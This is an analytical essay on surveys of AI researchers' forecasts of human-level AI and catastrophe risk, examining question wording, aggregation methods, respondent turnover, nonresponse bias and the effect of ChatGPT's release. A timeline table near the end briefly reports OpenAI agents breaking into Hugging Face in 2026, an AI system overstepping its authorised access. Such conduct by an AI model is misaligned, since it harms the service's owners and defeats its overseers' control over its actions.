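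The version about losing control got the highest answers in both waves. That is inconsistent, because a catastrophe that happens because people can't control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than all the kinds together. The 2023 samples were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference of about three percentage points. Naming a particular cause probably makes a catastrophe easier to imagine, and therefore makes it seem more likely. As a result, one person can report a median of 10% from the control version while another reports 5% from the general version for the same year.

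Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question lowered the mean answer only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Respondents may believe that nearly all the danger falls within the next century, or they may hardly notice the time limit. Each person saw only one version, so there is no way to check whether the same person would have given a lower number with the limit than without it.

The largest difference is between the old five-outcome question and the new questions. In 2023 nearly everyone answered both kinds, averaging 9% for "extremely bad" on the old question and between 14% and 19% on the new ones. One would expect higher answers to the old question, since it assumes that HLMI arrives and the new ones allow that it never will. The format may be responsible, because people dividing 100% among five outcomes have less left for the last one than people filling in a single number.

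Answers to the two kinds of question also moved in opposite directions between 2022 and 2023. The mean for the "extremely bad" box fell by five points, while the mean for the general question rose by half a point. The general question had only 149 answers in 2022, so a real fall of two or three points could have been missed, but probably not a fall of five. It is therefore doubtful that researchers became less worried in that year, even though answers to the question with the longest record suggest they did.

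Adding disempowerment to the question made the answers harder to interpret. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. Newspapers that shorten the result to "risk of extinction" therefore misstate what AI Impacts asked. The questions about how much concern a scenario deserves are also ambiguous. Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent may call a scenario concerning because it would be terrible or because it is likely, and the answers do not show which.

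Some changes of wording make no detectable difference. In 2023 AI Impacts gave part of its sample a slightly updated question about the priority of AI safety research, which added work on biased AI models to the list of examples. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable, even though the new example might have appealed to people who care about fairness but not extinction. The team combined the answers.

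### Do people who say 5% mean 5%?

A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues raises a more basic doubt about estimates of small probabilities. They asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. When they first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the estimates were nearly a million times lower. A reduction of a million times would turn ESPAI's 5% into 1 in 20 million, a risk very few people would worry about.

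Katja Grace thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem for ESPAI. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 25% or 50%. If 5% is a clumsy way of writing a tiny number, these answers must be too, which is hard to believe of 50%. She adds that the effect has been seen only once, as far as she knows, and that researchers' training with numbers might protect them from it. Even if other teams repeated the finding, it would be unclear whether the estimates people give after reading about lightning are better.

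Her last argument is that people who think about AI risk for long enough will come across other examples of unlikely events. If such examples cut estimates by a factor of a million, the people who had thought most about the subject should give very low numbers, but in ESPAI their estimates are similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher. This argument is weaker than the others, because people who already find the risk alarming are more likely to keep thinking about it, so their high estimates may have come first.

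The point about whole numbers is good, but it applies only to people who have a tiny probability in mind. Others may have no number in mind and write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The lightning example could give these people a scale they lacked, or it could just pull their answers towards the very small number on the page. The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which change affected the answers. Giving the same treatment to a random part of an ESPAI sample would show how much it affects researchers' answers. For now, the 5% is better evidence that researchers don't dismiss the risk than it is of the risk's size.

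### Analysis as a kind of wording

Respondents never see the curves that analysts fit to their answers, and they don't choose how analysts combine the curves. Adamczewski varied these steps for the 2023 data and found that some matter a lot and others hardly at all.

The fitted curves are often poor, because least squares tends to fit two of a person's three points well and the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cuts the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000. Adamczewski judges the fits extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers. He tried a different measure of error, other standard distributions and some curves of his own that pass through all three points. The combined forecast barely changed, presumably because most of the individual fits were acceptable.

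AI Impacts combines the forecasts by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski prefers the median. As with the invented forecasts of Ada and Cleo, a few people with very short timelines can raise the early part of a mean curve, and a few with very long ones can lower the late part. For every milestone Adamczewski checked, the median curve starts lower than the mean curve and ends higher. The well-known 50% years for HLMI and FAOL are about the same with either method, but a claim like "a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027" depends much more on which one is used.

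He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which some forecasting specialists recommend and which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, although that person's estimate is ten times lower. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This method fails on the ESPAI data because a single answer of exactly 0% makes the group's answer 0%, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

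The largest change came from treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. Adamczewski pooled the answers with equal weight and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling accounts for nearly all of the shift in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073, since the median method alone leaves the HLMI date about where it was. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. His argument for it is practical: people will quote a single date whatever the analysts do, and if they have two to choose from, they will pick the one that suits them. He would rather not reduce the result to one year, and suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely by 2048 (20%) and probable by 2103 (80%).

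A single forecast year is especially misleading for full automation of labor (FAOL). Individual forecasts of its probability by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. The 50% year is when the group's combined forecast reaches 50%, but few members would put the chance at 50% for that year. The direction of a trend can also depend on which probability is reported. Between 2016 and 2023, the estimated year for a 50% chance of FAOL moved earlier, while the year for a 10% chance moved later.

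Next to these choices, the one-year shift that new code and data cleaning made to the 2022 result for HLMI is a small matter.

### Comparing dates

AI Impacts has asked about HLMI in the same words, in the same two framings and with the same weights, and it analysed the 2022 and 2023 answers with the same code. Framing therefore can't explain the thirteen-year drop between those waves, because it raises or lowers both results together. Even if everyone in 2023 had got the fixed-years framing, their forecast would have been 34 years, still a little shorter than the 37 years the team calculated for the two framings combined in 2022. Grace and colleagues checked the FAOL drop directly by comparing only people who got the fixed-probabilities framing. If opinion hadn't changed, a drop as large as the one they found would turn up by chance about once in 200 times.

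Dates from different surveys are not comparable in this way. The mistake is easiest to make with the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, because its 50% year, 2060, is close to the 2061 and 2060 of the first two ESPAI waves. But Zhang and colleagues used a looser definition than ESPAI. They asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could meet that definition while failing at nearly a tenth of the tasks, doing worse than the best workers and costing more than the people they replace.

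Zhang and colleagues also combined people's forecasts differently. They took the median shape and the median scale of the individual gamma curves, because they had evidence that this produces more accurate forecasts and because outliers affect it less. Applied to the 2016 answers, their method gives 2058 instead of 2061.

The looser definition should have produced earlier dates, but it didn't. Respondents may have largely ignored it and given their date for "human-level AI" in general. Or researchers may have come to expect powerful AI later than they had in 2016, and the looser definition cancelled this out. Zhang and colleagues asked 49 of the 2016 respondents again, using the old wording, and they did give later dates, but the group is too small to settle the question. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was also lower in 2019, at 2% against 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023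 waves, but the 2019 respondents were judging the effects of a less capable kind of machine.

Changes of definition can also create an apparent trend. Zhang and colleagues counted nineteen surveys about the arrival of human-level AI, going back to 1972. Most of the combined forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but those since 2016 were later, mostly between 2040 and 2070. Part of this shift may have come from the stricter definition that AI Impacts began using in 2016, rather than from experts becoming less optimistic.

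The poll by Müller and Bostrom shows how much two surveys must have in common before their dates can be compared. Its respondents gave a median of 2040 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, while the first ESPAI wave a few years later produced 2061. Much of that difference could come from the method. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years at fixed probabilities, the framing that yields earlier dates, and 2040 is the median of individual answers. The mean of the same answers is 2081. The nearest equivalent in the 2023 wave is the fixed-probabilities group's median of 20 years, or 2043. Matched for framing and statistic, the two polls differ by three years, although they were taken ten years apart and the later one used a harder definition. This could mean that experts had become slightly more optimistic about timing or that their views hadn't changed, but it hardly suggests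 that they had become much more pessimistic.

Even when a question is worded carefully, a report of the answers can misstate what it asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, a forecast of the panel's opinions that the institute reported as the probability of the scenario itself. Readers commenting on the forum post *Introducing LEAP* objected that panelists had not been asked for a probability, and the institute corrected its report.

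### The same words in a different year

A question's meaning can change between surveys even when its wording stays the same. The clearest example is the fixed-years question, in which "within 10 years" meant by 2026 in the first ESPAI wave and by 2034 in the fourth. Analysts therefore need the fitted curves to compare waves.

The milestones present a harder problem. AI Impacts has kept every task from 2016 in the survey, including any that its own team would judge AI to have achieved. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, another forum post, complained that the 2022 respondents still put several milestones about five years away that ChatGPT met a few months later, and at least one that AI had clearly met already. Others might not count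 those milestones as met. If the commenter is right, the respondents may have been badly informed, or they may have assumed that the system had to do the task reliably, which the description doesn't require. People who have seen AI do a task impressively and then fail at it have good reason to expect more, and respondents in 2016 had seen less of this.

Answers depend more on wording when the term is loosely defined. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. The poll defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. This definition leaves out physical work and cost and doesn't require the system to do every task. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al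 AI* (2026), 22.3% said that such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years, 19.4% expected one in three to five years, and 3.9% thought there would never be one. The sample is small, but since many respondents think today's systems already qualify, the answers reflect how researchers judge the systems they already use as well as what they expect.

The definition of HLMI is stricter, which leaves less room for respondents' understanding of it to change, but it could still change. Respondents now have to decide whether "unaided machines" includes a language model that runs other software, searches the web and asks a person for missing information, which respondents in 2016 had little reason to consider. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people explain aloud what they think each one means as they take the survey. If it did this at every wave and published the results,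 readers could see whether respondents still understand the definition the same way.

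## How much of the change comes from new people rather than changed minds?

AI Impacts used the same question wording and analysis code in 2022 and 2023, but the forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI still moved thirteen years earlier. The group surveyed did change. Four new venues supplied authors in 2023, and the two old venues gain new authors every year as the field grows. The evidence suggests that these changes in who was surveyed explain at most a few of the thirteen years. The smaller changes between 2023 and 2024 are less certain because the response rate fell by a third.

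### A field with few veterans

The mailing lists give a rough measure of how fast the field has grown. In 2016 AI Impacts wrote to 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 people who had published there in 2018. For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts split all the 2021 authors at random between its own survey and another team's, and wrote to about 4,271 people in its share. If the split was even, the full list would have had about 8,500 people, about five times as many as the 2016 list.

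Even if all 1,634 people on the 2016 list had published at the same two conferences in 2021, they would have made up only 19% of that year's authors. So at least four in five of the people eligible in 2022 were not on the 2016 list. The true share must be higher, since many of the earlier authors will have left the field or published elsewhere. Some people who were not on the list had surely been working in AI in 2015 without a paper at either conference.

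The later lists are harder to compare. For 2023 the team collected about 21,800 names from six venues and found addresses for 92% of them. It sent almost the same number of invitations for 2024, but that number depends on how many addresses the team can find, so it doesn't show that the field stopped growing.

Respondents' career lengths also point to rapid turnover. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so at least half had entered it in 2018 or later. In 2016 the median career had lasted six years, according to Grace and colleagues. The typical respondent was thus about as new to the work in 2023 as in 2016, and few of the 2016 respondents can have answered again in 2023.

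The timing is evidence against turnover having moved the HLMI date. Most of the list changed between 2016 and 2022, but the date moved by only one year. The date then moved by thirteen years in about fifteen months. Turnover could still have mattered in the earlier period if newcomers with short timelines offset veterans whose timelines had grown longer, and there is a little evidence for that.

### Which groups answer differently

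New people change an average only if they answer differently from the people they replace, and being new to the field doesn't seem to make much difference. In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, and Grace and colleagues found the same for time in the field and citations in 2023. An influx of young researchers alone should therefore not have brought the expected date forward.

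In 2016, forecasts differed greatly by where respondents had studied. The combined forecast put HLMI 30 years away for respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia and 74 years away for those with one from North America. For the two countries with the most respondents, the forecasts were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Grace and colleagues used undergraduate institution as a proxy for where people came from, and many of the Asian respondents were by then studying or working elsewhere.

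For jobs, the size of the gap depended on the question. The table shows the median number of years from 2016 until machines could do each job.

| | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 131 | 169 | 104 |

Respondents educated in different regions almost agreed on when machines would replace truck drivers, where there were working prototypes to judge by, but their dates for full automation were decades apart. Asian-educated respondents did not give the earliest date for everything, since those with European degrees expected machines to replace AI researchers soonest.

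Grace and colleagues also ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. In this model, people with North American degrees forecast waits for HLMI 2.9 times as long as people with Asian degrees did, and people with European degrees forecast waits 1.7 times as long. In the 2019 survey, respondents with Asian degrees gave timelines 49% shorter than those with North American degrees, and Grace and colleagues report a significant gap in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

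The 2023 gap of 11 years isn't directly comparable with the 2016 gap of 44 years, because the 2016 figure is the gap between Asia and North America alone, while the 2023 figure is the gap between Asia and all other regions combined. North Americans gave the latest dates in 2016, so comparing Asia with them alone was bound to produce a larger gap.

Regional differences on risk are smaller and point in both directions. In 2023, respondents with Asian degrees gave a median 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those with European or North American degrees. But on the five-outcome question, the Asian-educated group was more hopeful than the North American group. Its median was 15% for an extremely good outcome, compared with 10%, and 10% for an outcome bad on balance, compared with 15%. Both groups gave a median of 5% to the extremely bad outcome.

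About 22 women answered the 2016 survey (5.4% of respondents), too few to show whether women's views differ from men's. In the regression, women expected HLMI somewhat sooner than men did, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true difference could easily be zero.

In 2023, people in industry and people in academia gave the same median probability of 5% both to extinction or disempowerment and to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. People in industry were slightly more optimistic about good outcomes, with medians of 12.75% for extremely good and 30% for good on balance, compared with 10% and 25% in academia. But "industry" in these data includes anyone who works at a company, and most of them don't work at the few firms that build the most advanced systems.

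Researchers at those firms seem to hold different views from academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth.

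*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic with American adults. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. These figures can't be combined with ESPAI's because not all the staff are researchers and the comparison group is the public, not academics.

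Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks ESPAI underrepresents these researchers, whose employers now publish less. If they expect HLMI sooner than other authors do, underrepresenting them makes the combined date later. Suppose their forecasts were 10 years earlier than everyone else's and their share of the sample fell from 15% to 5%. The combined date would then move about a year later even if nobody changed their mind. This composition effect would have offset part of the shift towards earlier dates, not caused it.

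How much someone has thought about the subject may also matter, but the published results conflict. In one table of the 2023 preprint, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. The first group's median must then be above 10%, yet the next table gives a median of 5% for both groups, so at least one of the tables must contain an error. The difference was more modest on the extinction-or-disempowerment question, where the medians were 9% for those who had thought more and 5% for the others.

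Differences between kinds of expert can be much larger than these differences among people who publish at AI conferences. In a 2022 forecasting tournament by Karger and colleagues, 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts gave 3%, and a group of 15 specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. In a February 2026 survey, 59 attendees of a summit on existential security gave a median risk of 25% and a date of 2033 for artificial general intelligence. They presumably thought the danger was serious before they arrived, as did the Harvard audience described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, whose median answer fell between 40% and 60%.

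None of these groups is the single right one. But a journalist who quoted the AI experts in 2022 and the summit attendees in 2026 would report that expert concern had risen eightfold, even though most of the difference might come from comparing different groups of people.

### Splitting a change into two parts

If a sample consists of groups whose sizes and answers we know in both waves, simple arithmetic separates the effect of changed membership from the effect of changed answers. For each group, let s₁ and s₂ be its share of the sample in the earlier and later waves, and let m₁ and m₂ be its average answer. The change in the overall average is the sum of two parts, each added up over all the groups:

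composition part = Σ (s₂ − s₁) · (m₁ + m₂)/2

views part = Σ (m₂ − m₁) · (s₁ + s₂)/2

Summed across groups, the composition part is each group's change in share times its typical answer, and the views part is each group's change in answer times its typical share. With two groups, the composition part equals the change in one group's share times the average gap between the two groups' answers.

In an invented example, 30% of the earlier sample has degrees from Asian universities and expects HLMI in 30 years on average, while the other 70% expects it in 41. In the later sample, the two groups are equal in size and expect it in 17 and 28 years. The average wait has fallen from 37.7 years to 22.5, a drop of 15.2. The Asian-educated share rose by 20 points and the gap between the groups was 11 years both times, so the change in composition accounts for 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 years of the drop. Each group's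 expected wait fell by 13 years, so changed views account for the other 13.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that Asian-educated respondents forecast a date 11 years earlier than other respondents did. This gap gives an idea of how much the regional mix could have mattered. A 20-point rise in the share of Asian-educated respondents would bring the overall date about two years closer. Even a change from no Asian-educated respondents to only Asian-educated respondents would have moved the date by 11 years, less than the 13 observed.

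The formula is exact for averages, but the ESPAI date comes from averaging probabilities rather than dates, so the combined date of two groups is not exactly the weighted mean of their separate dates. The difference is often small. For example, two groups might have forecasts that follow gamma curves with shape 1 and reach 50% after 17 and 28 years. If the group with the earlier date grows from 30% to 50% of the sample, the combined date moves from 23.9 years to 21.6, a shift of 2.3 years, compared with 2.2 from the formula.

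The 11-year limit is exact. Before the earlier group's 50% year, both curves are below 50%, so their average is too. After the later group's 50% year, both are above it. So the combined date lies between the two groups' own dates, whatever their sizes, and a change in sizes alone can't move it by more than the gap between those dates.

The weak point of this estimate is the gap between the forecasts of Asian-educated respondents and everyone else, which was eleven years in 2023 but may have been wider in 2022. The 2016 data allow a high estimate of it. A third of the respondents whose region is known had Asian degrees. Their forecast was 30 years and the whole sample's was 45, so the others' must have been roughly 52 to 56, a gap of 22 to 26 years. With a gap that wide, a 20-point rise in the Asian-educated share would bring the date about five years closer. To account for all thirteen years,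 the share would have had to rise from a third to about nine-tenths, and such a large change in who publishes at AI conferences would be hard to miss.

An unmeasured trait could have a larger effect than region, but to explain the drop it would have to be linked to very different forecasts and also become much more common in the sample within fifteen months. If forecasts from researchers with and without the trait differed by 40 years, for instance, another third of the sample would have to have it. Chance is an even less likely explanation. If opinion had not changed, a drop as large as the one observed among respondents who got the fixed-probabilities framing would occur about one time in 10,000.

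The views part of the formula doesn't measure changed minds directly. The Asian-educated respondents in 2023 were mostly different people from those in 2022, so the group's average can change because different Asian-educated researchers answered. Using finer groups reduces this problem, but only asking the same people again can remove it.

### Asking the same people, or people from the same venues

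To check whether adding four venues in 2023 had changed the results, Grace and colleagues compared the full sample with the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The two groups' opinions were very similar in every comparison.

If NeurIPS and ICML authors had kept the 2022 forecast of an even chance by 2060, the 42% who came only from the new venues would have needed to forecast an even chance by about 2037 to bring the combined date to 2047. This rough calculation assumes everyone's forecasts followed shape-1 curves. A 23-year gap between the two groups would have been obvious in the comparison.

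The check covers the new venues but not turnover at the old ones, since the people who published at NeurIPS and ICML in 2022 were not all the same as in 2021. The best evidence on turnover comes from 2019, when Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave usable forecasts that the team could match to their earlier answers. Each person got the same definition of HLMI and the same framing as in 2016.

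The combined 50% year for those 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076, so their expected wait grew from 46 years in 2016 to 57 years in 2019. The change was not statistically significant, though with only 49 people a real change could fail the test. Either way, the result gives no sign that they were already moving towards earlier dates.

The 49 people who answered again also differed from those who didn't. Only 14% of them had Asian degrees, against 29% of the others. That may be why their 2016 forecast was later than the whole sample's, 2062 against 2058 by the same method. Losing people who had forecast earlier dates doesn't distort the comparison between the 49's answers in 2016 and 2019, but it makes the 49 a poor guide to what the other 303 thought by 2019.

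The researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave 2060 for human-level AI, sixteen years earlier than the veterans. Some of that gap should come from the looser definition of human-level AI they received, and some may be luck. If any of the gap is real, turnover helped keep the combined date steady between 2016 and 2022 while the people who stayed moved their dates later. New people would then have hidden a change in opinion, whereas the usual suspicion is that they produced one. The data are too thin to say more.

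Nobody has published a comparable before-and-after result for the same authors across 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date moved most. The Forecasting Research Institute can ask members of LEAP, its standing panel, the same question again, as it did with its timeline questions in spring 2026. When the panel's median moves, an analyst can therefore check whether individual members changed their answers.

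LEAP began only in 2025, though, so it can't show how opinion changed around the release of ChatGPT. Its panel also extends well beyond machine-learning researchers, so a change in its median is not the same as a change among conference authors. And its panelists make forecasts every month instead of answering a single questionnaire. They may follow the news more closely because they know more questions are coming, and their views may then change faster than their colleagues' do.

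Whether LEAP's experts look optimistic or cautious depends on whom they are compared with. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did on 71% of the forecasts. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. But the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

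### The people who don't answer

At least 79% of the people invited to each ESPAI wave did not take part. In 2023, 15% of the invited researchers took part, and 47% of those who answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment gave that outcome at least a 10% chance. The true share among all those invited would be 7% if none of the others agreed and 92% if all of them did. Neither extreme is realistic, and the disagreement is about how far the survey result is from these extremes.

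A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post presenting the 2023 results, considers the possibility that people who fear AI were much more likely to answer the survey. If they were about three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share of researchers who give at least a 10% chance of disaster would be nearer 20% than the 40% in the survey. The arithmetic is right, because if the true share is p and worried people are k times as likely to answer, their share among respondents is kp/(kp + 1 − p), which turns a true 20% into 40% when k is about 2.7.

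The commenter finds such a large effect implausible, for good reasons. The invitation spoke of progress in AI, so people had no obvious way to know they would be asked about extinction. Opinions on one subject also rarely influence an unrelated decision, such as whether to fill in a form, so strongly. If they did, dozens of other traits should have equally strong effects, and they can't all be large at once. The commenter adds that even a fall from 40% to 20% would be comparable to the survey's other sources of error, so readers shouldn't rely on the exact percentage.

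Grace and colleagues make a similar case from their data. Most groups responded at similar rates in 2023. Only 7.6% of participants said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and 10.3% about its social impacts, so the sample isn't full of people devoted to the subject. In 2016, 8% said they had thought "a great deal" about the timing. If the survey had attracted more and more enthusiasts as response rates fell, that share should have risen, but it stayed about the same.

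The team ran a similar check in 2016, looking up public information on about 400 respondents and 400 people who had ignored the invitation. Respondents were slightly less likely to have Asian degrees (30.5% against 34.3%), and correcting for that would bring the date forecast in 2016 less than a year closer. They also had fewer citations (2,741 on average against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). The paper calls these differences small, which understates the citation gap, but neither trait predicted the timelines, so they can't have biased the date much. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents had published less influential work than non-respondents, and that they were more likely to be academics.

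Such checks can't compare opinions, because the opinions of people who don't answer are unknown. Two researchers with the same degree, job and citation count may still differ in how excited or alarmed they are about AI, and that might decide who replies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract optimists, while the forum commenter addresses the concern that they attract pessimists. These biases would push the risk estimates in opposite directions, but both might well make the forecast dates earlier, since people who are excited about AI and people who are worried about it both tend to think that powerful AI is coming soon.

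The 2023 payment experiment comes closer to a real test, because AI Impacts drew the paid and unpaid pilot groups at random, with 1,003 addresses in each. Payment brings in people who don't care much about the subject, so if those who answer for free are unusually worried, they should be more worried on average than the paid group. With perhaps 150 replies in each group, the comparison could detect only a large bias. AI Impacts later offered the reward to the unpaid group too, so only replies from before then would count.

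People can also leave once they see the questions. Of those who started the survey, 73% finished it in 2022 and 95% in 2023. Some who dropped out in 2022 may have found the subject silly. The 2023 sample would then contain more sceptics, which should have made the dates later, not earlier. The effect is probably small, because more than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it.

Nonresponse bias affects the trend mainly if it changes between surveys. The response rate fell from 17% to 15% between 2022 and 2023, when the HLMI date moved by thirteen years. That fall seems too small to have changed the mix of respondents enough to explain the shift. The rate then fell from 15% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, so the 2024 results are the most exposed to this problem.

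A small change in who replied could explain the rise in concern especially easily. Across all three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, weighted by their number of answers, the share of answers that were 10% or more rose from 46.5% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Worried researchers would have needed to be only 1.2 times as likely to reply as the others, relative to 2023, to produce the whole rise. With a 10% response rate, that means about 11% of the worried and 9% of the rest replying. The average answer rose from 16.6% to 18.2% on the same basis. Given the spread of the 2023 answers, chance alone would produce a change that large about 3% of the time.

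The five-year change in the HLMI date is harder to explain by who responded. Suppose half of all researchers expect HLMI in 12 years and half in 50, again with shape-1 curves, so that the combined date is about 23 years away. For response alone to bring that date five years closer, the people with shorter timelines would have to become twice as likely to answer as the others. The forum commenter considers that kind of selection effect implausible, and it would have had to appear within fourteen months. A smaller bias combined with some real change of opinion could produce the same five years.

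## What did ChatGPT's release and later events do to expert views?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost four months after the second ESPAI wave closed and more than ten months before the third one opened. The forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between those waves. ChatGPT's release may well be the reason, but one survey before the release and one after it can only show that something changed in between.

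### What happened between the waves

| Date | Event | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | | First ESPAI wave |
| May 2020 | OpenAI announces its language model GPT-3 | |
| June–August 2022 | | Second wave |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | |
| February–March 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard; first open letter | |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google; second open letter | |
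| 11–24 October 2023 | | Third wave |
| 30 October–2 November 2023 | US executive order on AI; British AI safety summit | |
| December 2024 | | Fourth wave |
| April–May 2026 | | LEAP survey on timelines |
| July–September 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face; a researcher resigns in protest; Dario Amodei calls for slower development | |
| 1–9 October 2026 | | Cybernews poll |

Two open letters about AI came out in 2023 between the survey's second and third waves, a period AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months". The Future of Life Institute's letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's letter put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden signed his executive order six days after the third wave closed, and the British summit began two days after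 that, so neither could have affected the answers.

Everyone surveyed in the third wave had lived through all of these events, so separating their effects would require researchers who had missed some of them or a survey conducted between them. Researchers in China don't provide a comparison group, because many could reach ChatGPT even though OpenAI didn't offer it there, and Chinese companies had their own chatbots by October 2023. Comparing early and late replies wouldn't help either, because the third wave lasted only two weeks and no major event happened in the middle.

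### Six years with hardly any movement

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved by only one year, even though researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and OpenAI built GPT-3. If expectations had been shifting steadily, those six years should have produced a bigger change, so the thirteen-year jump is hard to explain as the continuation of an earlier trend.

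Respondents in 2016 already expected a lot of progress. If the next six years brought roughly as much as they expected, they could have been impressed and still had no reason to change their forecast date. GPT-3 had been available in some form for two years when the 2022 survey went out. On this reading, it was roughly on schedule, and something after the summer of 2022 was ahead of schedule.

Support for safety research rose before ChatGPT's release but hardly at all afterward. According to AI Impacts, the share of respondents who wanted society to give this research "much more" priority more than doubled between 2016 and 2022, to about a third, and was still about a third in 2023.

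### What researchers could have learned from ChatGPT

ChatGPT was a fairly modest technical advance. OpenAI built it on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and developers had been able to use closely related models for months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a larger step. If the researchers changed their views because of new evidence of what machines can do, GPT-4 probably explains a good part of the change that is usually attributed to ChatGPT.

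Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 32 individual tasks that were in both the 2022 and 2023 waves. The forecast date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. That is much smaller than the thirteen-year shift, but most of these tasks were expected much sooner to begin with. If respondents in 2022 had put a task ten years away, moving the date one year earlier would leave a wait of just under eight years in October 2023, about a fifth shorter than the original ten.

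The early part of the HLMI forecast also moved more than it seems to have. The year for a 10% chance went from 2029 to 2027, but measured from the date of each survey, the wait fell from seven years to four, or by 43%. The wait for a 50% chance fell by 37%. So the change wasn't confined to people with very long timelines. The whole combined forecast shortened by roughly the same proportion, and the shift in the 50% year looks much larger partly because that year was further off.

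Some of the big changes were in forecasts for work that chatbots had visibly improved at. Respondents cut the expected wait for an AI-written New York Times bestseller by more than half, which put it around 2030. They also expected machines to be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher a quarter of a century earlier than the 2022 respondents had. Both jobs involve a lot of writing, and the second also involves a lot of code. This pattern fits a response to new evidence better than it fits general excitement, although a researcher who had only read about chatbots would probably have changed the same forecasts.

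First-hand use may also have changed experts' views. GPT-3 was a developer tool with a waiting list until late 2021, and because it continued a piece of text, users had to learn how to get a sensible answer from it. Anyone could open ChatGPT in a browser and ask it a question. Many people who publish at NeurIPS or ICML work on images, robots or theory, and some of them may never have tried a large language model before ChatGPT. They knew the published results, but people discount benchmark scores more easily than help with their own code.

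If that was the main cause, researchers who already worked on language models should have changed their views least, since they had the least to learn. ESPAI asks respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest, so someone with the raw answers from both waves could check this. But the 2022 wave had only 738 respondents, so the numbers in each area might be too small to tell.

The least flattering explanation for researchers is that public attention influenced their answers. By October 2023 newspapers had been writing about AI for most of a year, often about the danger of extinction, and respondents may have repeated what they had read. The answers on risk don't fit this very well. The median probability given to extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. In 2023, after both open letters, 13% of respondents called the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI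 to do what its makers intend, one of the most important in the field, down from 21% in 2022. The share calling it "very important" rose over the same period, so the fall may not mean much.

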